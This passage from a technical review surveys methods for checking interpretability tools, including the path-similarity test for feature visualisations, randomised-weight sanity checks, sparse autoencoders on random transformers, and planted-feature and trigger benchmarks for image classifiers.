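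If $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$ are the three average correlations in a layer, the scaled score is

$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. With correlations of 0.50 between photographs of the same class, 0.40 between photographs of different classes and 0.42 between visualisations and photographs of their class, the score is 0.2.

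The researchers counted 138 layers and sub-layers in Inception-V1, the largest of which has 802,816 activations. They estimated that comparing all the validation photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared a sample of the possible pairs.

The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualisation of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes were. The score rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the optimisation maximises an output at the end of the network. Two other correlation measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in fine detail, and so in the early layers. But the mismatch extended into middle layers that Olah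 and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual picture would fail this check by recalculating both reference values with photographs from two other collections. One has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder, and standard networks lose about 10% to 15% of their accuracy on it. The other contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So being somewhat unlike the training data is not enough to explain the result, though visualisations may be much further from the training data than either collection.

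A visualisation can score low and still correctly show what activates a unit most. The bell pepper static does this, but it would probably score badly because no photograph looks like it. A low score does count against using a visualisation to explain how the network processes photographs, which is how researchers commonly use visualisations.

A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score well but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. This mistake is particularly likely with overregularised networks, because a strong penalty can leave a network relying on a single misleading feature such as a watermark.

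Geirhos and colleagues report the check for one network and one visualisation method. In a separate experiment with an adversarially trained ResNet50, they noticed that visualisations and photographs produced activations of more similar size than in an ordinary ResNet50. For some units, a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualisation. Making a network less sensitive to its input may therefore bring the activations produced by its visualisations closer to the normal range, although this similarity in size does not show which units the visualisations activate.

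### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when visualisation is guaranteed to explain a unit. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation tool gives its user one image with the lowest activation, one with the highest, and the activation for each.

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max})$$

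The user then applies some rule $D$ to predict the unit's activation for every other image. Without looking at the pictures at all, the user could always guess halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and would never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem shows that for many kinds of function no rule can promise anything better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ of such a kind, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with the same $\Phi$ for which

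$$\max_x\big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(f'_{\max}-f'_{\min})$$

The proof requires only simple functions, which a few rectified units can compute. Let the input be a single number between 0 and 1. One unit computes $\max(0,\,2x-1)$, which stays at 0 until the midpoint and then rises to 1. Another computes $\min(1,\,2x)$, which reaches 1 at the midpoint and stays there. Both have their lowest value at $x=0$ and their highest at $x=1$, so a visualisation tool can return the same two pictures for both. At $x=0.5$ the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so any single prediction for both must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

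| What the user knows about the unit | What the two pictures guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | no better than the halfway guess |
| It belongs to a network that minimises its expected loss | no better than the halfway guess |
| It is piecewise linear, or only ever rises or only ever falls | no better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | the error can still reach a quarter of the range |
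| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | no better than the halfway guess, unless the average slope between the two pictures is above $L/2$ |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | exact in some cases, no better than the halfway guess in others |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | exact |
| It is constant | exact |

The theorem assumes that the user has the true maximum, the minimum and the activations at both, which is more information than most published visualisations provide. But it also counts a rule as failing if it gets a single image badly wrong, so a person could still correctly predict how most units respond to most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often ordinary training produces units like those in their proof, though they point out that such units are simple enough for a network to learn.

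In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) object that the same argument applies to any evaluation. Researchers use test sets even though two networks can give identical answers on one and differ on some future input. This is a fair objection to dismissing visualisation altogether, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

### Nearly linear and low-rank networks

A strong penalty can simplify a network, so one might expect the theorem to be kinder to overregularised networks. The linear case is the most surprising entry in the table, because even a linear unit may not be recoverable from its visualisation. Take two units with two pixels each:

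$$f_A=0.1+0.9x_1-0.1x_2,\qquad f_B=0.9+0.1x_1-0.9x_2$$

Two units can both reach their maximum of 1 when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and their minimum of 0 when the pixel values are swapped, yet respond differently to other inputs. When both pixels are 1, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. If each pixel is limited separately, the picture that maximises a unit's output sets every pixel with a positive weight to its maximum and every pixel with a negative weight to its minimum, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

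The problem disappears if the image prior limits the length of the whole picture instead. The best picture of length $r$ is then proportional to the weight vector $w$, so the two units give different pictures, along $(0.99,\,-0.11)$ and $(0.11,\,-0.99)$. A unit $w\cdot x+b$ has highest and lowest activations $b+r\lVert w\rVert$ and $b-r\lVert w\rVert$, which determine $b$ and the length of $w$. The user can then predict every activation exactly. Geirhos and colleagues mention that such a constraint could make linear functions recoverable.

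A similar result holds for a unit that is only nearly linear. Suppose its activation differs from $w\cdot x+b$ by at most $\delta$ for every picture of length up to $r$. The best picture $x^*$ must do at least as well as the picture along $w$, so $w\cdot x^*\ge r\lVert w\rVert-2\delta$. The cosine of the angle between $x^*$ and $w$ is therefore at least

$$1-\frac{2\delta}{r\lVert w\rVert}$$

If the unit departs from linearity by at most 5% of $r\lVert w\rVert$, the cosine is at least 0.9, so the picture is within about 26 degrees of the correct one.

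Weight decay makes some types of unit more linear, but not others. A tanh unit computes approximately $z-z^3/3$ for a small weighted input $z$, so halving its weights reduces the relative error of the linear approximation to a quarter. A network of rectified units without biases doesn't become more linear, because halving all its weights only rescales the output. Lowering the slope limit $L$ doesn't help by itself either, because shrinking the weights lowers the average slope by the same factor.

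Low rank removes a different difficulty, the number of runs needed to measure a network's response directly. In the extreme case, a network responds to only one pattern $v$ and computes $g(v\cdot x)$ for some function $g$. The theorem still applies, because the units in its proof already have a single input, so the picture may show $v$ correctly without showing the shape of $g$. But an experimenter can measure $g$ by feeding in a hundred multiples of $v$. At ten values per pattern, two patterns require 100 runs and six require a million.

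A network like this also allows an exact test of plain gradient ascent. The gradient of $g(v\cdot x)$ always points along $v$, so the optimisation changes the picture only along $v$. Subtracting the starting noise from the final picture should therefore leave a multiple of $v$. If anything else remains, the tool or its image prior has added it.

Path similarity becomes less useful as the number of features falls. If a linear network has only one feature, the activations in a hidden layer are a fixed list of numbers multiplied by $v\cdot x$. The rank correlation between any two inputs is then 1 if $v\cdot x$ has the same sign for both, and −1 otherwise. Random static would score as well as a perfect visualisation about half the time. Even with more than one feature, photographs of different classes may become nearly as similar as photographs of the same class. If the correlations for these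 two groups differ by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the correlation for visualisations changes the scaled score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers in which the difference was below 0.01.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow responded to the path-similarity result with a visualisation method meant to produce more natural activations. They call its pictures prototypes and make them only for output units. The method starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability. It then raises the output for the chosen class while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels.

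At each step, the method also randomly rescales, rotates and shifts the picture, in the final settings by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, by up to 180 degrees and by up to half the picture. These changes are much larger than those Olah and colleagues used. Tagade and Rumbelow also optimised the pixels directly. They found that optimising the frequencies that make up an image, as the standard software does, gave less representative pictures.

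They made prototypes for 11 ImageNet classes and compared their activations with the average activations of 100 photographs from each class.

| Compared with the class average | Rank correlation, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation, Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Tagade and Rumbelow also measured L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between activations, which takes the size of the activations into account. By this measure, prototypes were closer to the class average than photographs of the class in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1. They also tested a stricter condition for rank correlation, which required the prototype to be at least as close to the average as every photograph of the class. They report that this held in 38 of the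 67 layers of ResNet-18.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of Geirhos and colleagues, who compared individual pictures with each other, because an average is easier to match. Suppose a quarter of the variation in activations comes from what the photographs of a class share, and the rest is specific to each photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.25, while a photograph and the average of many have a correlation of 0.5. A picture containing only the shared part could match the average perfectly. So a prototype can score higher than real photographs because it is typical, even if the network doesn't process it more naturally than a photograph.

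The way Tagade and Rumbelow chose their settings also makes the result weaker as an independent check. They tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting on ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest path similarity. They used the goldfish class, which was not among the 11 test classes, so they didn't fit the settings to the test pictures. But we should expect a method tuned for high path similarity to score well on that measure. The Inception-V1 result is somewhat more independent, because they tuned only on ResNet-18. Both researchers worked at Leap Laboratories and were assessing their own method, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

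Their comparison pictures do support the original finding on a second network, ResNet-18. For the classes "mosquito net", "Alaskan malamute" and "flute", the standard method gave average correlations of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, all below the 0.41 for photographs of other classes. Prototypes of the same classes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54.

Tagade and Rumbelow also tested the prototypes more directly, by using them to predict mistakes. The prototype for "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns more reliably on lighter-skinned people. On 50 photographs of each group from the internet, accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. If the network were equally accurate on both groups, samples of this size would still show a difference this large about one time in five.

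The other prediction had a clearer outcome. The prototype for "mortarboard", the square academic cap, had a much fainter face than the gown's prototype, so Tagade and Rumbelow expected the network to mistake caps for gowns when a face was visible. Accuracy on caps fell from 92.3% without a face to 70.5% with one, and the average probability assigned to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. They report only these two predictions, so it is unclear how often prototypes lead to wrong predictions.

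### Building real activations into the picture

Newer methods make similarity to real activations part of the optimisation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compares the picture being optimised with reference photographs, such as random images of a class, rather than maximising the chosen unit's activation. For both the picture and the photographs, it records each channel's activations at every position and sorts them by size. It then reduces the differences between values of equal rank. The picture therefore needs about as many strong and weak responses in each channel as a typical photograph has, though they need not be in the same places. This discourages the repeated eyes or feathers common in other visualisations.

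Görgün and colleagues checked whether ResNet50 assigned each class visualisation to the intended class. It did so for 99.9% of VITAL pictures but 21.3% of pictures made in the style of Olah and colleagues. CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, identified the correct class for 66.6% of VITAL pictures, 6.7% of Olah-style pictures and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL pictures higher and described them in words closer to the correct class.

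These results show that the pictures are recognisable, but path similarity can't serve as an independent check on them because the method optimises something very close to it. The reference photographs can also bring in content that the unit doesn't use. Suppose an overregularised classifier relies only on a watermark, while its early layers still respond to the shape of the animal. Matching the early activations could put an animal into the picture. CLIP would recognise it, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the animal.

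Görgün and colleagues address a similar problem in hidden units. A unit that detects ears may often be active in photographs with grass, so matching all activations would add grass to its visualisation. They therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they estimate with an attribution method. This removed irrelevant background in their example, but it makes the visualisation only as reliable as the attribution method.

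Other researchers use intermediate activations only for scoring. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) scores a visualisation's plausibility by measuring how far it is from real images of its class in a network's intermediate layers. The paper warns that none of its scores is sufficient alone. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) applies the idea to attribution maps. Adding the parts of an image that a map scores highly may restore the right output through unusual activations, so the paper compares the intermediate activations with those for the complete image. If the output is restored but the activations differ greatly, the network may have reached the same answer through a different computation.

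### Predictions by people

If a visualisation shows what causes a unit to respond, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with units from nine layers of Inception-V1. They showed participants nine reference pictures for a unit and two copies of a photograph that activates it strongly. Each copy was partly covered by a square of uniform colour, 90 by 90 pixels, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

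Groups of 50 online participants each saw a different type of reference picture, or none. They answered correctly 67% or 68% of the time with feature visualisations (the paper gives both figures) and 60% of the time without reference pictures. Participants did just as well with photographs that strongly activate the unit (66% to 67%), with a mixture of photographs and visualisations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Only the condition without reference pictures differed significantly from the others.

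Much of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63%, and so does choosing the copy whose covered patch originally had less contrast. With visualisations, people scored about seven points higher than without them, and four or five points higher than either rule.

Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the small gain. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, answered every question themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. Accuracy varied a lot between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, participants had to decide which of two different photographs activated a unit more, and natural photographs helped them more than visualisations did. Zimmermann and colleagues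 repeated that comparison online and got the same result.

The experiment tests both the visualisation and a person's ability to interpret it, so a perfectly faithful visualisation could still fail if it is too strange for anyone to use. The covered square also takes up about a sixth of a picture 224 pixels wide, so it may hide both an eye and the face around it. If a visualisation correctly showed that the unit responds to the eye alone, this task might not reveal the advantage.

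Above-chance answers don't contradict the theorem, because people can be right about the units that training happens to produce. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that a user can't know in advance which units these are.

### Comparisons between models

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine image models in a larger experiment, using 80 units from each. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. More capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants chose correctly 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% of the time for the transformer ViT-B/32.

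*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) found a flaw in this comparison. Colin and colleagues repeated the task for these two models but replaced the most strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues think participants did this by elimination. For example, someone who sees that a unit responds least to corn can reject the new photograph with corn in it. The most strongly activating pictures raised accuracy above these baselines by 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, so ranking the two models by this gain reverses their order.

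The same problem could distort a comparison between penalty strengths. If a penalty leaves only a few broad features, the wrong answer may become easier to rule out even if the visualisations are no better. Each network would need its own control with uninformative pictures.

Colin and colleagues designed a task that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of six vision transformers into features. For each feature, participants saw a visualisation, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where it was active in each photograph. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score compares the heatmap value at the clicked point with the rest of that photograph's heatmap, on a scale where 50 corresponds to the heatmap's average value. Other participants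 described features in their own words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

ViT-B, trained on labelled images, scored highest on the clicking task, at 86. The four general-purpose models, trained on captioned images or on images alone, scored between 71 and 79.7. Accuracy on other image tasks did not explain the difference. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score, so confidence in an explanation is poor evidence that it is right.

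This experiment can't isolate the effect of visualisations, because participants also saw photographs and heatmaps. The correct answers also came from an attribution method, though a second attribution method ranked the models in broadly the same order. Features that were active in small areas were easier to interpret. Weight decay can favour features spread over many pixels, and a feature that covers the whole picture has no particular place to click on. An overregularised network might therefore do badly in this experiment for a reason unrelated to the visualisation tool.

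Geirhos and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether simpler units are easier to understand from visualisations. They took 84 Inception-V1 units for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had measured how well people understood the unit from visualisations. For each unit, they ran feature visualisation for 512 steps from the 20 photographs that activated it most, and measured the angle between successive gradients. In a linear unit the gradient never changes direction, so the angle is zero. Units with smaller angles in the first few steps tended to have higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36.

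This correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the rankings. It became weaker when the calculation included all 512 steps. Another measure, the distance of the optimisation path from a straight line, had a correlation of 0.02 with the human scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest using regularisation or a different architecture to make units more linear. Overregularised tanh networks would suit that experiment, but rectified networks without biases would need a different penalty.

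## Checks where the answer is planted or erased

People bring their own ideas about what a network ought to use when they judge an attribution map. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the resulting problem. If the map highlights the object in a photograph, a person may accept it even though the network relies on something else. If the map highlights something other than the object, nobody can tell whether the tool or the network is responsible. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the correct answer in advance. They can erase what a network has learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, or plant a feature in the training data and check whether a tool finds it.

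### Random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. They tested this in four steps.

1. Make an attribution map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Continue down through the network until every weight is random.
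4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They randomised Inception v3, a later version of Inception-V1, in 17 stages, and also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results.

| Method | How it scores the input | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | slope of the output at each pixel | map changes |
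| GradCAM | sums the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | map changes |
| Guided Backprop | gradient, with negative values set to zero at each rectified unit on the way back | almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | product of the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps | almost none |
| Value times gradient | pixel value multiplied by its gradient | signs change, outline of the object stays |
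| Integrated gradients | like value times gradient, but with the gradient averaged along a path from a baseline image | signs change, outline of the object stays |

If $\bar x$ is the baseline image, the integrated gradients score for pixel $j$ is

$$(x_j-\bar x_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The outline stays because integrated gradients and value times gradient both multiply by the input. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black and have the value zero. With a black baseline, both methods give those pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the maps of any two networks agree on most of the picture. Random weights scramble the signs of the other scores. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored signs, the maps stayed similar, but when they kept them, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top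 layers were random. Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on whether the comparison includes signs.

In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backprop maps from these networks looked different from those of properly trained networks, but they still gave most of the digit a positive score. Someone who saw only the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

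Even a correct gradient map of a random network can look meaningful. Suppose a network applies one random 3×3 filter at every position, passes the results through rectified units and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units whose filters cover it are active. In a uniform area these units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern of active units changes. The map therefore traces the edges of the object even though the network is untrained.

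### Disputes over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Their maps would then be similar even if the saliency method were perfect.

To separate the two, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained ResNet18 to name the one from a chosen group of classes. Its accuracy was about 77%. In the published examples, Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both marked the relevant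 object, and their maps differed clearly from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

They chose the tasks so that the early layers of trained and random networks would differ, so a tool that depends only on the early layers could pass. Their results therefore don't show that Guided Backprop responds to every layer. In a later study, described below, Adebayo and other colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test on VGG-16 and found that Guided Backprop and several related methods again hardly responded to the upper layers. They cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that supports this finding.

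Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way researchers score the test. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ is the structural similarity index. For two patches with the same average, it reduces to

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is negligible, the index is simply the correlation. Two patches of unrelated static have a correlation of about zero, which counts as the largest possible change and therefore as a perfect pass. A tool that returned fresh static every time would beat every real method. Gradient maps of rectified networks resemble static, which may explain part of their success.

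Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure. If an experimenter randomises only the upper layers, a pixel that has no effect on the lower layers still can't affect the network's output, so it should score zero both before and after. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations around the randomised part. When they randomised single layers of a 34-layer ResNet, the outputs for the 1,000 classes often stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar as well.

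They then compared the maps with the effect of blurring patches of the photograph. By this measure, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient, value times gradient and integrated gradients, which reverses the order from the randomisation test. Blurring creates unnatural images, so this ranking isn't certain either.

The critics accept that a useful map must depend on the network. The randomisation test can therefore rule out a tool whose output stays the same when the weights are randomised, but it can't rank the tools whose output changes. Researchers still use it, for example on a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

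Feature visualisation would have a similar problem, because two runs that start from different noise can produce different pictures from the same network. An experimenter would have to check that randomising the weights changes the picture more than restarting the optimisation does.

A collapsed network allows a stricter test than a random one because its correct gradient map is zero everywhere. A random network still responds to its input, so its correct map is a complicated pattern that nobody can judge by eye. The test requires looking at the raw scores, though, because many programs rescale each map to a fixed range before displaying it, which could turn rounding errors into a visible pattern.

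### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model in which every weight matrix contained random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
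- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word at the input
- the model as it was before training started
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 parts and scored written descriptions of them, much as Jedryszek and Crook did. Here the score is the probability that a language model, given the description, ranks an example that activates the part above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

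In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations were also often similar for the two versions. The scores separated trained from random versions better in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

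Random layers can produce parts that are easy to describe because the layers preserve some of the structure of text. A token such as "Tuesday" always has the same embedding, and a random layer transforms that embedding the same way each time. If $z$ lists the few features present in an input and $x=Dz$ is its compressed form, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which contains the same features in different directions. An autoencoder can then find a part that responds to "Tuesday" and is correctly described as "the word Tuesday".

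To look for a difference that the scores had not shown, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each part's activation over different tokens. This is the quantity inside the exponential in Huesmann and colleagues' sparsity measure. It is 0 for a part that responds to a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because the control had high entropy throughout without representing anything abstract.

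Heap and colleagues show that a high average description score is not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found learned features. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find such features in trained models. The descriptions may even be faithful to the random network, which does respond to single words. For an overregularised language model, a good description score would therefore be weak evidence that the autoencoder had found the features that remained despite the penalty.

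The random versions that kept the size of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialisation did. Since weight decay shrinks weights, an experimenter should compare an overregularised network with a random one whose weights are equally small. Otherwise, a difference between the two could come from weight size alone.

### Planted backgrounds

Randomising the weights can show that an attribution map depends on the network, but not that it marks the right place. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on a classifier with a planted feature. They pasted all birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of bamboo forest, then trained the eight-layer classifier to tell birds from dogs. When it was shown only backgrounds, it chose the animal paired with that background 97% of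 the time.

The researchers used structural similarity to compare each map with two versions of the correct answer. The first version assigns the maximum value to the whole background and zero to the animal. Against it, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two methods based on squares or variances of noisy gradients scored below 0.08. The second version takes the method's own map of the background without the animal and sets the animal's area to zero. Against this version, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the highest came from one of the two low-scoring methods, which had scored 0.075 against the first.

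That reversal suggests the second comparison is too easy. It mostly measures whether the map of the background changes when an animal appears in front of it. A method that gives almost every pixel a score near zero would do well because two nearly empty maps resemble each other.

In the same study, the researchers planted errors by swapping 10% of the training labels. The maps for a mislabelled example were very similar to those from a network trained with the correct label, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99 for all methods. In an accompanying study, people who saw some of these maps relied mainly on the network's predictions to spot a faulty network.

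A more basic problem is that the network may have used features other than the planted background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. A map that marked part of the dog could therefore have been right. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares maps between pairs of networks and pairs of images. A network may give no weight to an object that correlates with the label if the background already predicts the label perfectly.

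### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the original content of the images useless. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then change the image according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to one class. A network that ignores the change has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the labels are independent of the birds in the photographs, so only the planted change predicts them. On a test set of 200 images, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by chance is then around $10^{-44}$.

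They trained 100 networks with 34 layers, each on a random pair of similar bird species and one of five changes: blur, brightness, colour, noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, they calculated the share of the map that falls in the changed area $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{j\in F}|s_j|}{\sum_j|s_j|}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of pixel $j$. The area $F$ must include every place where a change could have appeared. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class from the empty space at the top, and a map that marks the space is correct.

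Zhou and colleagues expected values close to 100%, but none of the five methods reached this consistently. SHAP, which estimates the average effect of adding each part of the image to different combinations of other parts, did best. It placed 69% of its scores in areas that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would have placed 40% there.

Even this design doesn't completely determine the correct gradient map. Suppose a network computes $10m+0.05\sum_i z_i$, where $m$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the watermark and the $z_i$ are 400 unrelated pixels with unit variance. Together those pixels typically change the output by about 1, so they practically never change the answer. But their gradients add up to 20, compared with 10 for the watermark, so a correct gradient map of this nearly perfect network would put only a third of its total on the watermark.

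A strong penalty can make this worse. In a linear network close to collapse, each weight is proportional to the pixel's covariance with the label in the training data. With 2,000 training images, the covariances of unrelated pixels differ from zero by about 0.018 on average by chance. Over 400 pixels this adds up to about 7, compared with 1 for the watermark. An experimenter who combines planting with a penalty therefore needs a large dataset and should measure how much each part of the image changes the output before judging the map.

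### When the useful feature moves

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, planted a feature whose position varies from picture to picture. Each picture in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals that is the same for every class. They trained ResNet18 and a fully connected network, using both standard and adversarial training.

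Gradient maps of the ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the mistaken marking of the block without the digit feature leakage, because the digit appears there in other pictures. They also prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

The cause is easiest to see in a linear network, whose gradient is the same for every picture. Since the digit is sometimes at the top and sometimes at the bottom, the network needs weights in both places, and the gradient map shows both every time. The map still measures sensitivity correctly, because drawing a digit over the square would change the output. It is wrong only if the experimenter wanted to know where the evidence was in this particular picture.

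Weight decay makes tanh networks closer to linear, so BlockMNIST would probably produce more leakage in an overregularised tanh network than in an ordinary one. A tool could then seem to get worse as the penalty grows, even though it still computes the gradient correctly. Planting each feature at a fixed position avoids this problem.

Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary image datasets, where they did not know the correct answer. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the highest gradient scores, and others on images that kept only the pixels with the lowest. If the gradients rank pixels correctly, the first group should be more accurate. Gradients from adversarially trained networks passed this test fairly consistently, while those from ordinary networks sometimes clearly failed it.

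### Triggers and graded networks

A planted feature can also be a trigger, a pattern that makes a network give an answer chosen by the experimenter. Entrants in a 2024 competition submitted methods for showing people what the triggers in an image classifier look like. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one entry, FEUD, which estimates a picture of the trigger, generates a verbal description and then refines the picture with an image generator to make it easier to interpret. The refinement resembles a learned image prior and could introduce objects that the network doesn't use, but the organisers knew the real triggers and could check the result against them.

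Eight of the competition's 16 triggers were everyday objects, and their success rates ranged from 17.6% for a chair to 42.8% for a doughnut. A fork, for example, was supposed to make the network answer "cicada", and did so in 30.8% of cases. If a visualisation of the "cicada" output shows no fork, the tool may have failed, or the fork may affect that output less than the features of real cicadas do.

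He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, tested whether maps reflected how much a network relied on its trigger. They took trained classifiers, continued training them with a small white square, the trigger, in the corner of 5% of the images, and saved the network at regular intervals. For each saved network, they recorded the probability of the trigger's answer, as a measure of reliance, and the share of the trigger that was among the 10% highest-scoring pixels. With a faithful tool, the two values should rise together.

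They added two related tests. One shows a trained network between 10% and 100% of the trigger. The other needs no trigger and compares changes in the map during ordinary training with changes in the loss. On CIFAR-10, the best three of ten methods, ranked by average correlation over the three tests, were covering the image with a moving square (0.71), a version of integrated gradients that averages squared scores over noisy copies of the image (0.71), and integrated gradients itself (0.62).

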